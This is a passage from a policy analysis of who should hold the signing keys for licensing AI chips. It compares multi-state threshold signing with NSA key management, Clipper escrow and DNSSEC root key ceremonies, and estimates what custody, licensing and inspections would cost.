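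**An unlawful government order.** A minister could tell the authority to stop renewing an ally's licences during a trade dispute, even though the law allows refusals only on safety grounds. Nobody would need to steal or forge anything, because the officers could comply by not signing, and the minister could replace any who objected. The log would contain no false entry, because a refusal produces no signature. The authority could also log every request and the reason for refusing it, which would give a court or the ally some evidence. But chips in full-time use would still stop within about 90 days, and the custody design would not prevent this.

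### Two officers under one command

The two-person rule works because two people rarely turn corrupt independently at the same time. If each officer independently has a 1 per cent chance of turning corrupt in a given year, the chance that two particular officers both do so is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that three do is 1 in a million.

An order from a shared superior removes that independence. If there is a 2 per cent chance of an unlawful order, and officers nearly always obey, the risk stays near 2 per cent whether approval takes two officers or ten. These numbers are invented, but with other numbers the risk would still stay close to the chance of an unlawful order.

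The Navy's two-person rule suits COMSEC because it protects the government's keys from spies, and the government is supposed to be able to use its own keys. Clipper went further by using escrow agents from two departments, but both departments belonged to the same administration, so the second agent gave foreign customers little extra protection.

### Signatures from several states

Suppose five states replace the five officers. A government can order its own officials to withhold a signature, but the other four states can still supply the three required. To get an improper licence, it would have to persuade two other governments. Three close allies could still act together, so a state outside their alliance should count how many signatures each bloc controls.

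The chips could enforce this without any unusual cryptography. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a short program for approving firmware. The program hashes the update, skips signers who aren't on the authorised list or have already been counted, checks each remaining signature, and accepts the update once k are valid. True threshold signing combines the states' contributions into one signature, but *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* points out that ordinary HSMs can't compute those contributions. Separate signatures are probably easier to start with, and they also show which states approved. O'Gara and colleagues still list systems for issuing licences jointly as a subject for research.

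Shared control can end in deadlock. Aarne and Petrie's basic design requires every approving state to sign a change to the chips' rules, so that the others can't write a rule aimed at one rival. Because each set of rules expires, all the chips lock if the states can't agree on the next one. A state that had secretly learned to bypass the lock on its own chips could refuse to sign and keep using them while the other states' chips were locked.

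Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing rules without changing them. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because two of three blocs could still refuse an extension and make demands of the third. If a single signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres.

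One suggested remedy is to keep each state's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so it can't approve two conflicting versions. The details are unsettled. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that a state can easily prove it signed something, but proving it didn't would probably take evidence from every device that holds its key.

For operating licences, Aarne and Petrie consider the opposite arrangement, in which any one of several major states can sign. A user would then lose the use of its chips only if all those states refused. This would protect users well in a trade dispute, but each state could also license its own chips forever, so the scheme couldn't restrain the states that hold the keys. A compromise might require three signatures for a chip's first licence and one for each renewal. A state with a key could then keep its existing chips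 running but couldn't add new ones alone. However, the group couldn't shut down a member's running data centre if it broke the rules.

### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

The internet already has a signing key that outsiders help to guard. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and DNSSEC adds signatures so that resolvers, the servers that look up addresses, can detect forged answers. The root key signing key is the trust anchor for these signatures. An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, operates the key as part of the IANA function. Verisign, an American company, holds the operational keys that sign the root's data.

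According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, the root key is usually used four times a year, each time to sign a three-month set of operational keys. The licence design has the same two-level structure, but the people involved are different. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the HSM, and they must come from separate organisations with no affiliation to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. They insert their cards one at a time and must stay for as long as the HSM is active. The policy publishes the PIN for every card, 11223344, so security depends on who has the cards and who is watching.

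Other outsiders hold seven recovery shares, and it takes five to rebuild the key that protects the backups. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share. If the chain of custody for a backup breaks while a new key is on its way to the sites, IANA must treat that key as compromised and can't put it into service. This rule is much stricter than the Navy's test, though a key that nobody relies on yet is also easier to throw away.

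CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) lists external auditors and occasional guests among those who attend the ceremonies. IANA publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs, according to its *DNSSEC Information* page. A foreign engineer can therefore check what the operator did on a particular day, which nobody outside the US government can do for a COMSEC account.

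Outside officers are harder to assemble than employees. In April 2020, presumably because of the pandemic, IANA signed operational keys for three quarters at once and held no further ceremony until February 2021. An AI chip authority could also sign in advance, but it would have trouble taking back a licence an owner had already received.

Losing a key can be harder to repair than having it stolen. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025), the operator can revoke a stolen key by signing the revocation with that key, as long as it still has a copy. It can't do that with a lost key, so people who run resolvers would have to install the replacement by hand. The operator aims to publish an interim key within 48 hours and must give at least 30 days' notice before relying on it. It expects to have at least 33 days of signatures in reserve, so it has almost no time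 to spare. In the licence design, the root key signs revocations partly so that the authority can retire a licence key it has lost.

Even a planned key change takes years. ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) explains that confusing signals from the root servers led ICANN to postpone the first replacement of the root key from October 2017 to October 2018. For the second, ICANN published the new key in January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) relays ICANN's announcement that the change went as planned but that some systems were affected. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, in the German newsletter Domain Brief, reports complaints about mail servers on older software and a home router whose firmware contained only the old key.

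These failures seem to have been few, and the router's owner could turn off DNSSEC checking. An AI chip's owner wouldn't have that option, because the scheme exists to stop owners from turning off the licence check. A chip that missed a change of root key would stop working, even after 21 months' notice.

The ceremonies are also easier to run than a licensing authority would be, because they produce only a few signatures a year, over keys that anyone can inspect. The authority in the example signs 400,000 licences that contain commercial details. It would be practical to fly in outsiders for the root key and for major firmware updates, but not for every batch of licences.

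Outside officers also don't put a key beyond the reach of governments. The operator is based in Los Angeles, and when the system began in 2010, ICANN managed the root key on behalf of the US Department of Commerce. A government that wanted an improper signature would still need to get three outsiders to cooperate or get past the HSMs, and either would be hard to keep secret.

### What secrecy adds and what it costs

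Some secrecy helps. An attacker who doesn't know the guards' schedule, the alarm layout or the officers' names has to find them out first, and may get caught doing so. Secrecy is also common in tamper-resistant hardware, where, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, attackers have a bigger advantage than in cryptography.

But a foreign government can't tell whether a secret system is secure or has a back door. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American standards, the DES cipher and a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Whether or not these suspicions are right, a buyer who remembers them will want to see how a chip key was made. Aarne and Petrie argue that states should design the critical parts together and justify each choice, because a weakness is harder to hide when a rival can question the design.

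An authority could separate the two kinds of information. It could publish the procedures, the public keys, the HSM software and the daily log hashes, and keep the guards' schedules and officers' home addresses secret. For licences, it could publish a hash of each entry, which would let an owner check that its own licence was in the log without showing competitors how many chips it had. (The authority would need to mix a random value into each hash, or competitors could guess the contents.)

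A stronger method is to make devices reject signed statements that have not been made public. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposes that devices accept a signed statement only if enough independent witnesses have signed it too. A thief with the authority's key, or a government that has coerced its holder, must then either control many of the witnesses or show them the statement. In tests, a prototype collected signatures from more than 8,000 witnesses in under two seconds and combined them into one compact signature.

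Witnesses often can't tell whether a statement is right, but they can make sure it doesn't stay secret. That would probably be most useful for firmware. Syta and colleagues worry about governments forcing vendors to send a compromised update to particular users, and an AI chip's firmware key would allow the same attack. If every chip required witnesses, the signer couldn't secretly prepare a special version for one country's data centres. Witnesses can't help if the signer refuses to sign, because there is no statement for them to see. If too many witnesses went offline or refused to cosign, they could also block a genuine security fix.

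### The case for an NSA-style custodian

Openness also has weaknesses, and they would matter more for AI chips than for internet names. Foreign intelligence services would have strong reasons to bribe, blackmail or threaten anyone who could license a rival's chips or shut them down, and publishing those people's names makes them easier to find. A volunteer who flies in four times a year with a smartcard has no security clearance and no counter-intelligence officers protecting him, and his employer may be in a country that can put pressure on his family.

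The NSA has decades of practice against such adversaries. Its staff hold clearances, it can enforce its rules on the people who hold its keys, and anyone who betrays a key can go to prison for life. The agency learns about threats that a civilian body might never hear of, such as the KGB's recruitment of code clerks. It may also have better hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reports rumours of advanced government work on tamper resistance, and says that states can probably break the best enclosures now on the market.

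A single agency can also act quickly. If someone steals a licence key, the NSA could order a replacement without waiting for other governments to agree. It also has the facilities to issue keys worldwide, which a new international body would have to build while under attack.

These serious advantages would probably be decisive for chips that the US government owns, but they are weaker for chips abroad. Vetting didn't stop Walker or Whitworth. The NSA's experience is also mostly in keeping keys secret, whereas foreign buyers would worry about lawful holders misusing them, and the agency's other main job is to intercept foreign communications. Better guards and faster decisions wouldn't reduce that concern and might make it worse.

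A state can use COMSEC practices to protect its own key while sharing control over chip licensing with other states. In a three-of-five scheme, where a license needs signatures from three of five states, the NSA could guard the American key with cleared staff, two-person rules and secret alarm systems. Each of the other four states could give its key to whichever agency it trusted. They wouldn't have to rely on the NSA's honesty, because its signature alone would not license a chip.

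## What KMI cost and what this implies for AI chip keys

In 2016 the Pentagon estimated that the second increment of KMI would cost $702.7 million. That is about $703 per chip if spread over one million AI chips, or about $70 per chip over ten million. These figures are not forecasts of what a chip licensing authority would cost, because KMI does different work and the estimate leaves out much of what the military spends on keys. But the estimate and related budgets help show which parts of such an authority would be cheap and which would be expensive.

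### The 2016 estimate

The Department of Defense reports KMI's cost in both then-year and base-year dollars. Then-year dollars reflect prices in the year the government spends the money. Costs in base-year dollars are adjusted for inflation to the prices of a single year, which is 2005 for KMI.

| | Original estimate, 2012 (then-year) | 2016 estimate (then-year) | 2016 estimate (2005 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
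| Development | $529.3M | $539.3M | $467.1M |
| Operation and support | $149.9M | $163.4M | $118.7M |
| Total | $679.2M | $702.7M | $585.8M |

Consumer prices have risen by roughly two-thirds since 2005, so the total would be nearly $1 billion in today's money.

The Pentagon doesn't say how many years of operation the $163.4 million estimate covers. If inflation averaged about 2 per cent, the gap between the two kinds of dollars implies that development spending centred on 2012 and operating costs on about 2021, so the estimate may cover a decade or more.

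The total grew by 3.5 per cent between the two estimates, but this probably understates the programme's cost growth. The original estimate dates from October 2012, nine months after KMI breached its cost and schedule limits, and probably includes the $49 million the Pentagon added for development in response. Without that money, the original estimate would have been about $630 million and the growth about 11.5 per cent. Adding the $49 million to the $702.7 million would probably count it twice.

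The government also carried most of the risk of cost overruns, because it chose contracts that reimburse the developer's costs. It thought nobody could estimate the development work precisely enough to set a fixed price. An AI chip authority would be at least as new, so its first budget would probably be just as uncertain.

### What the total leaves out

The estimate lists no money for procurement, although the Pentagon had approved initial production of up to 400 units by September 2012. The armed services probably paid for most of the equipment for their COMSEC accounts from their own budgets.

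The Army's budget for KMI is almost as large as the NSA's. The U.S. Army's *Information Systems Security Program* (2019), a budget document, lists $549.8 million for KMI equipment in fiscal years 2018 to 2024 and another $54.1 million for research. The money pays for account computers, planning software and fill devices, which supply keys to about 1.5 million radios and other end units.

Most of that money was only planned when the Army published the document in March 2019. HigherGov's *Communications Security (COMSEC)*, a page of budget data, gives the Army's actual spending on all COMSEC equipment, including KMI. Its totals for 2018 and 2019 match the Army's document exactly, so the $92.7 million the document lists for KMI equipment in those years was probably spent. From 2020 to 2024 the Army spent about $715 million on COMSEC equipment, 8 per cent more than planned, but HigherGov doesn't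 show how much went to KMI. The Army had expected to start buying a new fill device in 2022, but the start slipped to 2026, so some of the KMI money may have gone elsewhere.

The table also includes earlier Army spending, from the U.S. Army's *Information System Security Program-ISSP* (2016), and Air Force spending, from the U.S. Air Force's *Information Systems Security Program* (2018) and its 2019 successor.

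| Service spending | Amount | Fiscal years |
|---|---|---|
| Army KMI equipment | $549.8M | 2018–2024, mostly planned |
| Army KMI research | $54.1M | 2018–2024, mostly planned |
| Army fill devices (29,599 at $2,125 each) | $62.9M | Before 2015 |
| Army move from EKMS to KMI | $45.4M | Before 2015 |
| Air Force EKMS equipment | $20.0M | 2017–2018 |
| Air Force key management research | $6.3M | 2017–2019 |

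These items total about $740 million, slightly more than the NSA's programme. Some of this money may also be in the NSA's estimate, because the operation and support figure includes work "regardless of the type or source of funding". The two together total between $1.3 billion and $1.4 billion, depending on the overlap. That total mixes actual and planned spending at different years' prices, and includes some spending on EKMS.

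The Navy's share is harder to find. HigherGov's *Info Systems Security Program (ISSP)* lists a Navy request of $191.2 million for security equipment in fiscal 2026, but this also covers network defence and encryption devices. According to the same page, the NSA requires the Navy to update its key management hardware and software every five years, so the cost recurs.

The estimate probably also leaves out the people who run the accounts. By October 2016, 549 accounts had moved to KMI, and there seems to be no recent public count. If each had one full-time manager who cost $100,000 a year in pay and benefits, the managers would have cost about $55 million a year. Three years of this would have used up the whole operation and support estimate, without counting any alternates, clerks or auditors.

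EKMS had its own costs, and so does Increment 3. DOT&E gives no price for Increment 3, and no total seems to be public. GovConWire (2025) reports that Leidos, the main contractor for Increment 3, won a separate contract for key management and cyber security engineering worth up to $120 million over five years. Some of that work may support KMI or the services' own systems, so adding the contract to the other figures would be unsafe.

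### The estimate for Clipper

Clipper is a closer comparison in one respect, because the government held secrets for commercial chips. In June 1994 a Senate subcommittee asked NIST about its estimate that the escrow facilities would cost $14 million to set up and about $16 million a year to run. NIST (1994) explained its legal authority to spend the money and did not dispute the figures.

Five years of escrow would have cost $94 million on that estimate, or roughly $200 million at today's prices. This was a forecast, and NIST had spent only about $268,000 on Clipper and the related technology in the first seven months of fiscal 1994. The NSA reported its own spending separately.

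The escrow agents held keys for 17,000 chips that March. At $16 million a year, custody would have cost $941 per chip per year, more than 60 times the price of the chip. If the agents could have handled a million chips with the same staff and safes, custody would have cost $16 per chip per year.

### Dividing KMI's cost by the number of chips

If a system has a fixed cost F and an extra cost v for each chip, the average cost for n chips is

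average = F / n + v

Dividing $702.7 million by one million chips gives $703 per chip, and dividing it by ten million gives $70. This treats the whole cost as fixed, assuming that nine million more chips would need no extra staff or computers. If $500 million were fixed and each chip added $50, the averages would be $550 and $100. The Pentagon's estimate doesn't separate fixed costs from variable ones.

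The choice of what to divide by is also somewhat arbitrary. The same $702.7 million comes to $1.28 million for each account that had moved to KMI by October 2016, or $468 for each of the Army's 1.5 million end units. (The true cost per end unit is lower, because KMI also serves the other services.)

Even so, the averages give a sense of scale. Leading AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars. At an assumed price of $30,000, $703 and $70 are 2.3 and 0.2 per cent of the price. In today's money, they would be closer to $1,000 and $100. Nvidia alone sells millions of data-centre chips a year, so a worldwide scheme could plausibly reach ten million chips within a few years. A scheme that covered only new exports to certain countries might take much longer to reach one million.

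Judging by these percentages, the cost of key custody is unlikely to rule out a large scheme. But the percentages are a poor guide to what any particular scheme would cost, since most of KMI's work is delivering secret keys to equipment around the world, and chip licences aren't secret.

### Three systems for a million chips

A better approach is to price the parts separately. The first system below has only signing sites, which keep the root key and sign firmware. The second also renews a licence on every chip each quarter, and the third adds physical inspections.

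All three cover one million chips for five years, at today's prices. The chips belong to 5,000 owners, in the same proportion as in the custody design described earlier, and sit in 500 data centres. The amounts are assumptions, not quotes from suppliers.

| Cost | Low case | High case | Five-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing: buildings and equipment | $5M, using existing buildings | $90M for three new sites | $5M–$90M |
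| Signing: staff | 15 people at $200,000 a year | 100 people at $250,000 a year | $15M–$125M |
| Signing: audits, ceremonies, repairs | $1M a year | $10M a year | $5M–$50M |
| Licences: software | $20M | $300M | $20M–$300M |
| Licences: reviewing requests | 1 hour per batch | 10 hours per batch | $12.5M–$156M |
| Licences: help desk and computing | $5M a year | $40M a year | $25M–$200M |
| Inspections: visits | 100 a year at $25,000 each | 2,000 a year at $100,000 each | $12.5M–$1,000M |
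| Inspections: laboratory tests | None | 1,000 chips at $50,000 each | $0–$50M |

Adding up the parts gives these totals:

| System | Five-year cost | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Signing sites only | $25M–$265M | $25–$265 |
| Signing sites and licences | $83M–$921M | $83–$921 |
| Signing sites, licences and inspections | $95M–$1,971M | $95–$1,971 |

**Signing sites.** Staff would cost much more than cryptographic hardware. Ten HSMs would cost only $500,000, assuming $50,000 each. But keeping one guard on duty around the clock takes about five people, so two guards at each of three sites would require about 30. Four ceremonies a year like those for the internet's root key would add only $200,000 a year, assuming each brought in ten outsiders at $5,000 per person for travel and expenses.

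This system would have the same kinds of costs as KMI's core nodes: secure buildings, trusted hardware, a backup site, security testing and specialist staff. It wouldn't need key processors at hundreds of accounts, or fill devices. Clipper's estimate, about $200 million in today's money, is much closer to the high case than the low one, which suggests $25 million is optimistic for a government project.

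**Licences.** If each owner sent one batch per quarter, the authority would receive 20,000 batches a year. Reviewing them would take 12.5 people at one hour per batch, or 125 at ten hours, assuming each person works 1,600 hours a year. One hour might be enough to confirm that nothing has changed since the last renewal, while ten would let a reviewer look into the owner, the location and the planned use.

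Like KMI, the licensing system would have to pay for ordering websites, user identification, databases and help desks. The high case for software is a little over half of what KMI spent on development, while the low case assumes the authority can adapt commercial products. The low case for support looks doubtful, because KMI's help desk was short of experienced staff for years.

The cost of licensing depends more on the number of owners than on the number of chips. If the same 5,000 owners had ten million chips, the cost of signing and licensing might hardly change, and the average would fall to between $8 and $92 per chip. If there were also ten times as many owners, the authority would need about ten times as many reviewers and help desk staff, and the average would be between $42 and $413 per chip. Dividing KMI's total by ten million chips gives the same figure in both cases.

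**Inspections.** In the low case, two inspectors spend a few days at each of 100 data centres a year, so each data centre gets a visit about once every five years. In the high case, six inspectors spend two weeks at every data centre four times a year, which would take more than 500 full-time inspectors. The high case also includes the laboratory tests that Aarne and Petrie suggest for one chip in a thousand, at $30,000 per chip and an assumed $20,000 per test.

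KMI's total is least useful for pricing inspections, because the services pay for most audits of their own accounts. A better comparison is a Defense Department contract for COMSEC work with countries that buy American equipment. HigherGov's *Communications Security (COMSEC) Accounting and Manager Support Services* lists a ceiling of $40.4 million from May 2019 to May 2024, or about $8 million a year. The contractor stores and transfers keys and equipment, trains local staff, and periodically inventories and inspects. This figure is much closer to the low case, but checking a sealed package against a list is easier than checking thousands of chips in a working data centre.

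Inspections don't require licences, so a scheme that only checked where chips were could combine inspections with the signing sites for $38 million to $1,315 million. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the Chip Security Act is far lower, at $12 million, but it doesn't seem to include signing sites or regular inspections abroad.

### Shared control and costs outside the authority

If five states each kept their own signing sites, as in a three-of-five scheme, the signing costs would rise to between $125 million and $1,325 million. The states could share one licensing office, but a state that doesn't trust the others would want its own reviewers to check each request before it signed. In the high case, five review teams would add $625 million. Shared control might therefore cost more than KMI did, though each state would pay only its share.

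Changes to the chips could cost more than custody of the keys. If secure meters and tamper protection added 1 per cent to the price of a $30,000 chip, they would cost $300 per chip, which is more than the signing sites would cost per chip even in the high case.

Outages could also be expensive. If an hour's use of a chip is worth $2, a failure at the authority that stopped all one million chips for a day would cost their owners $48 million, almost twice the low estimate for running the signing sites for five years. An authority that saved a few million dollars a year by leaving out a backup site or understaffing its help desk could easily cost chip owners more than it saved.
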